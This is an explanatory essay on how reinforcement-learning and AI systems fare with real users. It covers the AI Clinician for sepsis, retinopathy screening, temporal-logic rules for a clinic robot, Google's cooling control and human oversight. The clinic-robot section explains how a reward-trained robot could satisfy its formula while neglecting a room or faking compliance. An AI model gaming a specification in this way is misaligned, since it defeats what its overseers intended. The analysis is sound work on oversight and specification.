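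Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments with the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy on their own and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than the AI alone. Somebody who knew only the AI's accuracy could not have predicted this difference.

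Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. They did not test this, but it fits the earlier example of the farmer who follows her adviser in ordinary weeks and decides for herself after heavy rain.

A sceptic could use the same table to argue for better algorithms. Where the AI was better than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, so the simplest improvement would be to remove the person. People also gained more from working with the AI in those cases than they did on average (0.74 against 0.64). Even in the hotel experiment, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, closing most of the 18-point gap between them and the AI.

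That argument is sound if average accuracy is all that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it often isn't, because a person may be worth keeping if she prevents rare but very damaging errors. Suppose an adviser working alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and five of them are disasters that each do as much damage as 100 ordinary errors. The total damage equals 95 + 500 = 595 ordinary errors. With a farmer checking its advice, errors rise to 130 because she sometimes overrules good recommendations, so by error count alone the adviser does better without her. But she catches all but one of the disasters, which reduces the total damage to 129 + 100 = 229.

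The meta-analysis also mostly covers one arrangement, in which the AI gives its input and a person makes the final decision. More than 95 per cent of the systems worked this way. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to show much. About 85 per cent of the results came from choices among fixed options, which are unlike flying a drone with a copilot. The results also varied enormously between experiments. Studies in which AI failed to help people may have gone unpublished, so the gain of 0.64 is probably too high. These limits don't make accuracy a good predictor, but they do mean that the loss of 0.23 applies to a common laboratory arrangement and can't be treated as a general rule about people and machines.

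### Photographs too dark to grade

Laboratory experiments usually have good lighting and a working internet connection. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied the use of a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Nurses photograph patients' eyes, and patients may then wait weeks for a specialist to read the photographs. The Google system, an image classifier that did not use RL, could assess them within minutes and had matched specialists in earlier tests.

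The system rejected any photograph that was not clear enough for it to grade reliably. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21 per cent. A patient's pupils need to be wide for a good photograph, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken to widen them. Nurses found the rejections frustrating, especially when they thought a photograph was readable. Patients whose photographs the system rejected were told to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean travelling and missing work. Slow internet connections also caused delays. During one screening session, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

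Rejecting doubtful photographs is a sensible safety measure. It also helps keep the accuracy figure high, because that figure covers only the photographs the system grades. If the system rejects 21 of every 100 photographs and grades about 95 per cent of the rest correctly, it gives a correct result for about 75. Raising its accuracy to 99 per cent would add about three correct results, while halving the rejections would add about ten. At some clinics, darkening the room with a blackout curtain might therefore have helped more than several months of work on the classifier.

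An algorithm that could read dim photographs and run without the internet would have helped. But the developers had to watch nurses at work to learn that dim photographs were a large part of the problem, since they could not have found this by testing on clear photographs. Some problems also had nothing to do with image quality. A system that detects more disease sends more people to a distant hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected the referrals to cause hardship. The researchers later had eye specialists review rejected photographs with the patients' records before referring anyone, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey without changing the classifier.

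The study relied mainly on observation and interviews and did not compare patients' health with and without the system, so it can't show that the system did more harm than good. It does give good evidence that the same software can be easy to use or a nuisance, depending on whether the clinic has a dark room and a fast internet connection.

### A robot that cannot keep its own rule

Some developers hope to make a system safe by proving it will obey certain rules. Such a proof covers only the rules somebody wrote down, exactly as they are written. The second case study by Xiao and colleagues is a good test of this because its rules are short enough to check by hand.

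A simulated robot carries supplies around a small clinic, laid out as a grid of four by four squares. The researchers specify its job in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. According to *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026), this logic can express order, persistence and conditions, which makes it popular for planning robots' movements. The robot's task is:

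□◇(Equip ∧ ◇((a ∨ c) ∧ ◇Chrg)) ∧ □¬S

The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words, the robot must keep returning to the equipment room, then visit treatment room a or c, then the charging station, and must never enter storage room S.

Xiao and colleagues say the robot has to assist doctors in rooms a and c. But the formula requires only "a or c", so a robot that delivered every load to room a would always satisfy it, while the doctor in room c received nothing. A nurse would notice this within a day, but a program that checks whether the robot obeys the formula would never report it.

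The clinic also has an ethical rule. Patients sometimes put medical waste in the bin at the end of the hallway, and the robot must then take it to a disposal point at the front desk. Xiao and colleagues write this as a hard constraint, meaning one that the robot must obey without exception:

□(Waste → ○FD)

"Waste" is true when the bin contains medical waste, and "FD" is true when the robot reaches the disposal point. The arrow means "if … then", and ○ means "at the next step". The rule therefore requires the robot to be at the front desk one step after waste appears. The robot moves one square per step, so it cannot satisfy the rule if it is two or more squares away when waste appears.

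Even from the next square, the robot can't be sure of obeying the rule, because each move has only a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. The bin contains medical waste 10 per cent of the time, and the robot's deliveries never end. If waste appears independently of where the robot is, the robot will eventually break the rule, whatever it learns. If the simulator gives each step an independent 10 per cent chance of waste, a robot that spends 20 steps far from the front desk has an 88 per cent chance of breaking the rule at least once.

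The part of the formula after the arrow also doesn't mention the waste, so a robot could make "FD" true by going to the front desk with an empty compartment and leaving the waste in the bin. As long as the waste stayed there, the robot could best obey the formula by waiting at the front desk, but then it would never deliver any supplies.

The printed formula may be a slip. Xiao and colleagues leave the results for the hard rule to a companion paper by Li, Cai and Xiao, *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments under ethical constraints* (2025), and the software used there may implement a different version of the formula. *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments for complex tasks* (2024), a doctoral thesis by Li, one of the survey's co-authors, also reports turning ethical standards into constraints and testing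 them in simulation. Researchers in this field know that rules can be impossible to satisfy, and *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020), which shares two authors with the companion paper, covers planning for such cases.

Replacing "at the next step" with "eventually" would make the rule achievable, but it would also let the robot leave the waste for a month. The clinic presumably wants a deadline. Suppose the whole job takes six moves and a failed move only wastes a step. The robot would then meet a six-step deadline 53 per cent of the time and a ten-step deadline 99.8 per cent of the time. Somebody has to decide how long the waste can safely stay in the bin and what failure rate is acceptable, and an infection control nurse is better placed to do that than a programmer. Logic can express the decision precisely.

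Xiao and colleagues write that automaton-based model checking guarantees the hard constraints. The automaton is a small program that tracks how far the robot has fulfilled the formula. But the robot learns from a reward, not from the formula itself. The reward includes 1 point for reaching a state the automaton accepts, and a neural network stores what the robot has learned. The automaton can show that a particular run broke a rule, but it doesn't prove that the trained network will never break one. Chance movements also limit the guarantee. On each move, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of slipping to one side and a 5 per cent chance of slipping to the other. If its route passes an open door to the storage room, it is more likely than not to have slipped inside at least once after 14 passes.

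### A penalty for waiting

In a second version, Xiao and colleagues turn the waste rule into a soft constraint. The robot may postpone the disposal, but it loses 0.01 points for each move it makes while the waste is waiting. It already loses 0.1 points for an ordinary move. Ignoring discounting, a detour of six extra moves to dispose of the waste therefore loses it 0.6 points, the same as the penalty for leaving the waste for 60 moves. In the run that the survey illustrates, the robot takes the waste to the front desk. Whether it goes soon enough depends on the size of the waiting penalty, and Xiao and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.01.

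They also say the robot recharges before it deals with the waste because the penalty is small "compared to the risk of depleting its battery". This explanation sounds sensible and could easily persuade a clinician, but the rewards they list include no penalty for an empty battery. The robot goes to the charging station because that completes the delivery cycle, which earns a point.

The survey's conclusion goes further than the case study supports. It says the hard constraints "were never violated", but the runs shown in the case study use only the soft rule. It also says the method improved safety compared with other planners without making the robot less efficient, but the case study contains no comparison with other planners.

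Writing rules in logic still has a large advantage. Anyone who learns seven symbols can find the faults described above, which no one could do by reading the weights of a neural network. Each fault also has a technical fix, such as replacing "or" with a requirement for both rooms, or adding a deadline. The case study shows that a proof moves the risk from the robot's behaviour to the wording of the rules. People who know the clinic can help find mistakes in that wording if somebody shows them the rules in a form they understand.

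They might also question whether the rule should be absolute. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a nurse requests supplies for room c, but the robot abandons the delivery to deal with the waste and then has to fetch fresh supplies. If the patient in room c is bleeding, a robot that follows the rule perfectly does the wrong thing by delaying the supplies.

### What lies outside the system

The clinic's rules describe rooms, waste and a robot but leave out the waiting patient. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists often make this kind of mistake, drawing a system's boundary around the software and leaving out people and institutions that help determine its effects. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap.

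Research on fairness in machine learning has examined software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Researchers can check whether the scores are equally accurate for different groups. But a judge makes the decision, and she may follow the scores for some defendants and ignore them for others. Her decisions could then be unfair even if the scores passed every fairness test.

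Selbst and colleagues describe four other traps, and the systems discussed so far provide examples of most of them:

- The portability trap is moving a system to a setting for which it does not suit, such as an eye-screening program that needs a dark room.
- The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of a disputed idea. The trust score that penalised cleaner water did this.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it. Pilots in the drone-landing study flew less carefully once they were used to the assistant.
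- The solutionism trap is assuming that the best solution must involve technology at all.

RL has its own version of the framing trap, because a developer has to decide what to include in the environment. Suppose 200 farms in one valley use the same adviser, and each loses 5 kg of nitrate to the river if a storm comes within three days of fertilising. If farmers choose their own dates over three weeks, a storm affects about one farm in seven and washes about 143 kg into the river. If the adviser tells them all to fertilise on the same day, a storm in the next three days washes in 1,000 kg at once. The average loss per farm is the same in both cases, because most storms in the second case affect no farms. A simulation of one field would show no difference, so a better algorithm trained in it would not protect the fish from the larger release.

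Selbst and colleagues, however, reason from examples and don't measure how many failures come from narrow boundaries. Every model has to leave something out, so after any failure a critic can point to something beyond the boundary. Widening the boundary may itself be a technical fix, because once somebody has thought of the storm, a developer can simulate the whole valley and spread out the dates.

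Somebody has to identify the problem first, though, and asking a water company is more likely to reveal it than running a program that has only simulated one field. Selbst and colleagues recommend paying attention to the design process and including social actors within the boundary. Before releasing the farm adviser, its developer could ask the neighbours, the contractor and the water company what might go wrong. She could then widen the boundary only for answers that might change which advice is best or who gets hurt.

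### When a better algorithm is enough

Plenty of automation works even though its users don't understand it. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking by releasing and reapplying the brakes many times a second. Few drivers could explain this, and they don't need to. In the drone-landing study, an assistant that was good at landing drones nearly doubled the success rate, although a few participants didn't notice it.

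Measures aimed at users can also have disappointing effects, so an explanation won't necessarily supply what a better algorithm lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. They suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on the type of task, the relative abilities of people and AI, and how the two divide the work. Villavicencio and colleagues likewise found that displaying uncertainty did not improve people's answers to medical questions.

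However, an average can combine explanations that help with others that harm. The experiments in the meta-analysis also differed in many other ways, and heatmaps did help factory workers and radiologists who could check the marked areas themselves. But a developer who adds an explanation without testing it doesn't know whether it will help, just as she wouldn't know whether an untested algorithm would work.

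Anti-lock brakes also have advantages that many RL systems lack. Everyone agrees that the goal is to stop while keeping control of the car. Engineers can test the brakes on ice, gravel and wet roads before anyone buys them. Only engineers and inspectors need to understand how the brakes work, and they already do. A simple RL controller with a clear goal and a well-tested range of conditions could have much the same advantages. The farm adviser is different because farmers disagree about the goal, the system can face weather outside the range it was trained on, and nobody knows until September whether the advice was good.

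An algorithm can therefore sometimes be good enough by itself, and trust, usability and understandability do not always matter as much as reliability. But an algorithm's own test score is not sufficient evidence that it is ready for use, because somebody chose the goal and the test conditions, usually without involving the people who will work with it. Developers have to test the algorithm together with the people, rules and surroundings in the place where it will be used, and have those people check the goal. The results may show that the system needs a better algorithm, or they may show that it needs a darker room, a different rule or no person in the loop, although Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

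## What happened when RL systems reached their users?

The AI Clinician, an RL system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, has the best-documented history of any RL system that advises experts. More than 100 intensive-care doctors have tried its advice in experiments, but it is still a research system. Google's cooling controllers and some health apps have moved beyond the research stage, but their decisions are easier to check or less dangerous to get wrong.

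### What the AI Clinician decides

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, kills more than 40 per cent of hospital patients who have it, and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. A better balance could save many lives.

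In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states, based on 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. The policy chooses one of five levels for each of two treatments, which gives 25 possible actions. It earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

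On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a second set of records, from 128 American hospitals, doctors had given vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, while the policy recommended them 30 per cent of the time.

### How to judge a policy from old records

It would be unethical to let an untested policy treat patients, so the researchers estimated its value from what doctors had already done. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices. For each four-hour step, it calculates:

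ratio = probability that the policy would choose the dose given / probability that doctors would choose it

A patient's weight is the product of these ratios. The policy's estimated value is roughly the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

For this calculation, the researchers assumed that the AI Clinician takes its preferred action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1 per cent of the time. Suppose that doctors choose its preferred dose for half the patients in a certain state and one alternative for the other half. If the 1 per cent is spread evenly, the ratio is 1.98 for a patient who received the preferred dose and about 0.0008 for one who received the alternative. A single disagreement therefore reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

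The average patient's record had about 14 steps. If doctors chose the policy's dose half the time, independently at each step, fewer than one of the 3,417 test patients would match the policy throughout. Even with 80 per cent agreement, only about 150 would. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a small group of patients, who may differ from the rest.

In the records from the 128 hospitals, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This pattern could appear even if the policy's advice were no better than the doctors' own. Very ill patients are more likely to die, and they often need large doses that change quickly, so any two dosing plans are likely to differ more for them.

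### Why giving no drugs scored so well

The 2018 paper also estimated the value of a policy that never gives either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. Doctors would reject the implication that patients with sepsis are better off without either treatment.

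An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 100 patients, 60 have mild sepsis and receive no drugs, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are severely ill and receive drugs, and 24 of them survive. With 100 points for each survivor and −100 for each death, the doctors' average is 62. The zero-drug policy matches the doctors' treatment only in the mild cases, so its evaluation uses only those 60 patients and gives it an average of 90. The records contain no severely ill patients who went without drugs, so they can't show how such patients would fare under the policy.

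Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the method evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that it has not simply learned to withhold treatment, but its score may still be inaccurate, because the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice may have been unusual in other ways.

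Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The record may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, and the policy could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and described it as an initial compromise with the available data.

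Another of the critics' arguments is weaker. They built their own version of the system and showed that it recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours. But their version used one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. As Komorowski and colleagues replied, one patient's record from a different model is weak evidence about the original.

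*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises an earlier criticism that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Common treatments have reliably poor results in these patients, while a rare one may look good because a few people who received it happened to survive. The AI Clinician's developers excluded the rarest actions to reduce this risk. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended action, but in the other 237, nearly a third, at most 5 per cent had.

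The dispute showed that a high score calculated from old records is too weak a reason to use the policy on patients, though it didn't establish that the policy is bad. Its developers agreed that it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. Their university had been less cautious, publishing an announcement entitled *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

### Teaching the policy what doctors consider dangerous

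In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four dangerous decisions. One was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Another was to give the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was already high. They then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each such decision.

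| Who chose the treatment | Dangerous decisions, out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained policy made 12 per cent fewer dangerous decisions than the doctors, but still made nearly 19,000. Like the clinic robot's penalty for waiting, the penalty for dangerous decisions discourages them without forbidding them. A ban would also have blocked those that doctors had good reasons for.

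There may be many such reasons. Doctors gave little or no treatment in 54 per cent of the cases where blood pressure was very low, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records may omit information that influenced these decisions. The policy's new score may also be unreliable. Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy 99.5 points, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the reward still ran from −100 for death to 100 for survival, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies of sepsis under the original policy, which is not believable.

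### What doctors did with the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) built a screen showing the AI Clinician's recommendations and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they used it on real patient cases. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but didn't noticeably change how often they agreed with it.

Some clinicians ignored the advice in every case, and others always accepted at least part of it. A third group either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest followed one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiating. For example, a doctor might accept the vasopressor dose but give more fluid.

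Negotiating may be good medical practice, but it makes the policy's estimated value less relevant, because that value is calculated as if doctors follow both parts of the recommendation now and keep following the policy afterwards. If a doctor changes the fluid dose every four hours, the patient receives a treatment plan that neither the doctor nor the policy would have chosen alone.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The table shows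 how far the doses prescribed with this extra information were from those of doctors who saw only the data.

| Extra information | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant for the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not for the other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation had almost no effect. These averages don't distinguish increases in dose from decreases, and the cases had no known right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the AI influenced doctors, but not whether it improved their decisions.

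The explanation was also poorly suited to this purpose. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the typical patient in the assigned state. This helps explain why the software put the patient in that state, but not why a particular dose is best for people in it. Some doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. Doctors in training rated their likelihood of using such a system at an average of 2.55 out of 5, and senior doctors at 2.16, even though both groups' prescriptions had changed.

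### Would doctors stop dangerous advice?

The same research group then ran a study in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each saw six patients. For each patient, they chose doses, saw a recommendation, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe, so the study tested the doctors, not the AI Clinician.

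Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 92 per cent, but that includes cases in which a doctor asked for a second opinion without stopping the advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, which probably made them easier to spot than most real errors. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried to persuade each doctor not to stop the advice, and two junior doctors changed their minds.

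How useful this checking would be depends on how often the advice is unsafe. Suppose a real system gives 1,000 recommendations and 20 are unsafe. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations, but also about 284 of the 980 safe ones. If the safe recommendations were better than the doctors' own plans, stopping that many would remove much of the system's benefit.

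*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The screen showed four kinds of explanation at once, so the study doesn't show how doctors would have used any one of them alone.

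Doctors may not need an explanation to recognise an extreme dose, since they know what a normal one looks like. An explanation would be more useful for advice that is slightly wrong or surprisingly good, but the simulation didn't include such cases.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that used advice with realistic faults. The researchers first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions to make, with one of three kinds of advice.

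Physicians chose the best treatment in 56.3 per cent of decisions when they received simple recommendations, and in 42.9 per cent when the advice was less prescriptive. Always following the simple recommendations would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8 per cent of decisions. The researchers think that even weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment. This is encouraging, but comparing the physicians' choices with the AI's advice doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

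None of these experiments involved treating a patient. In 2018, the developers planned a trial in British hospitals, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation as ongoing, and in 2025, Festor and colleagues described such systems as not yet in clinical use. Until there are trial results on patient outcomes, the claim that the AI Clinician could save lives depends on the disputed estimates from old records.

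### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Mistakes are easier to detect and reverse when cooling a data centre. Sensors show within minutes whether the temperature is safe, the electricity meter shows how much energy the system uses, and engineers can return to the old settings if the new ones don't work.

Evans and Gao announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016) that neural networks had learned to recommend settings for pumps, chillers and other equipment. At first, operators carried out the recommendations themselves. According to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), operators said they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment. They also said following its advice took too much effort and supervision. Google responded by letting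 the software control the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the new system predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and chose the one expected to use the least within its safety limits. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The software then checked the chosen action against limits the operators had set, and a separate control system at the data centre checked it again. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, which would return the building to its ordinary rules.

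Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. They said they had restricted the system's choices, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. Both announcements came from the companies that built the system, and neither was a controlled study of the operators. The method they describe is also closer to prediction followed by a search for good settings than to Q-learning.

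*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later gave a fuller technical account. In live experiments at two commercial sites, the RL system cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent. These savings are much smaller than those at Google's data centres, but the buildings and the systems that RL replaced were different, so the percentages don't show that the technology got worse.

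The cooling system became more usable when operators had less to do. Giving doctors less to do would be a bad solution for the AI Clinician, because a hospital can't measure the effect of a dose as directly as a meter measures energy use, and a patient's death can't be reversed.

### Prompts on a phone

In some RL systems, users are part of the environment the system learns about. A health app, for instance, may decide several times a day whether to send someone a message encouraging them to walk or brush their teeth. One unhelpful message does little harm, but too many may lead the user to ignore or delete the app.

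Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, argue that these systems face two difficulties that game-playing agents mostly avoid. They can't try thousands of actions on one person, and people, phones and health services change between releases. The survey therefore describes a repeated cycle in which the agent learns while people use it, and researchers then analyse the data and revise the agent before the next deployment. Because people decide on these revisions, the cycle can produce more than a better policy.

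The first version of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, did not use RL and sent its suggestions at random. Klasnja and colleagues tested it on 44 adults for six weeks (*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, 2019). At first, people walked more after a suggestion, but the effect faded. For the next version, Liao and colleagues designed an RL algorithm (*Personalized HeartSteps*, 2020) that started from the earlier data and tracked how many messages a person had recently received, so that it could take into account that a message sent today may make tomorrow's less effective.

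Oralytics uses a similar approach to encourage toothbrushing. Before each morning and evening brushing session, its agent decides whether to send a prompt. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella et al., 2024) explains that researchers have to plan for faults before such a trial begins. The Oralytics software checks for problems during the trial and switches to a backup procedure when, for example, new data fail to arrive. This protects participants from a malfunctioning agent and preserves the data researchers need afterwards.

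Oralytics's developers also keep the agent's probability of sending a prompt between 20 and 80 per cent, so it sometimes sends a prompt that it predicts won't help and sometimes withholds one that it predicts will. This is slightly worse for the user each day than always following the agent's best guess, but it makes the agent much easier to evaluate. Researchers know the exact probability of every decision, and every kind of situation includes people who received a prompt and people who didn't. Importance sampling works much better here than it did for sepsis, because no single decision can multiply a person's weight by more than five.

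Intensive-care doctors couldn't randomise doses so freely. But when they don't know which of two treatments is better, a trial that chose between them at random would give much stronger evidence about a policy than another analysis of old records.

### Prototypes for power grids and air traffic

Power grid operators and air traffic controllers have to choose quickly among many possible actions, so their work seems well suited to an RL assistant. But assistants for them are still mostly prototypes.

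Marot, Donnot and colleagues organised a competition in which agents ran a simulated grid and had to warn a human operator before failing (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). A number called the attention budget stood in for the operator. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent without enough points could not send an alarm.

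If a blackout occurred, the most useful alarm was one sent 35 minutes earlier. For alarms between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, the score was:

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × F

F was 1 if the alarm named the right part of the grid and 0.67 if it didn't. A correct alarm 25 minutes before a blackout therefore earned 60 points. An agent that failed without a useful warning lost 200, and one that avoided a blackout earned 100.

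The alarm budget is a clever way to make an agent selective, but a crude model of a human operator. An agent that avoided a blackout got full marks even if it sent needless alarms, and the budget allowed about ten of those a week. A real operator might well have stopped listening after that many. The scoring rewards timely warnings, which could help people trust an agent appropriately, but it does not take anyone's trust into account.

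The European research project MAHALO tested machine-learned advice on working air traffic controllers, who had to keep aircraft apart. This is better evidence about users than an attention budget can provide, though the aircraft were simulated.

### How the cases compare

The table separates results that researchers measured from claims that developers made about their own systems.

| Case | Trust | Usability | Understandability |
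|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | **Measured:** doctors changed their doses after seeing its advice | **Measured:** doctors gave low ratings for likely use | **Measured:** explanations added no influence. **Claimed:** its decisions are "clinically interpretable" |
| Google's cooling system | **Claimed:** operators stay in control and can switch it off | **Claimed:** direct control removed the effort of following advice | **Claimed:** operators learned new practices from it |
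| HeartSteps | **Measured:** people walked more after early suggestions, a sign of reliance | **Measured:** the effect faded, possibly because messages became a burden | Not a main subject of the trial |
| Power-grid competition | Represented by a formula | Represented by the attention budget | **Measured:** whether an alarm named the right area, without testing whether operators understood it |

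The AI Clinician's developers claimed in their 2018 paper that its decisions are interpretable. They had ranked the measurements that best predicted when the policy would give a drug. After Jeter and colleagues objected, the developers agreed that this ranking doesn't explain the advice for an individual patient, which is what a doctor needs explained.

The cooling system has the best evidence that it works but the least published evidence about the people who work with it. Researchers studying the AI Clinician have measured the doses doctors choose, their opinions and even their eye movements, but have not shown that any patient benefits.

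## Does putting a person in charge make deployment safe?

The doctors in the simulated ward stopped most of the unsafe doses, but they had almost every advantage an overseer could want. They could see the patient, they knew what a normal dose looks like, the software waited for their answer, and they made the final decision. Many people who oversee real systems lack at least one of these advantages.

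### What an overseer needs

A person can stop a system from causing harm only if she can see what is happening, has time to act, knows what to do, has the authority to do it, and has a control that works. Suppose a contractor supervises a self-driving fertiliser spreader near a stream. He can't protect the stream if his screen shows only how full the tank is, or if the spreader reaches the bank two seconds after it turns the wrong way. He may also fail because he doesn't know where the stream runs, needs the farmer's permission to stop work, or has a stop button that depends on a weak phone signal.

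If each of the five conditions holds in 90 per cent of emergencies, independently of the others, all five hold in only 59 per cent. A stop button that always worked would raise that to only 66 per cent. Appointing an overseer establishes only who has the authority. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight.

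### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why automation can make an operator's job harder even though it does more of the work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a reliable machine, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She also needs more skill than normal, because she has to take over when something unusual is happening. And she needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which there is no time to build in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that operators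 of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

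Bainbridge's most serious objection is that companies install automation because it makes better decisions than people, and then ask people to check those decisions. Operators can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If they have to check the details, she argued, the computer must decide by a method and at a speed that they can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. A policy stored in a neural network rarely meets that requirement.

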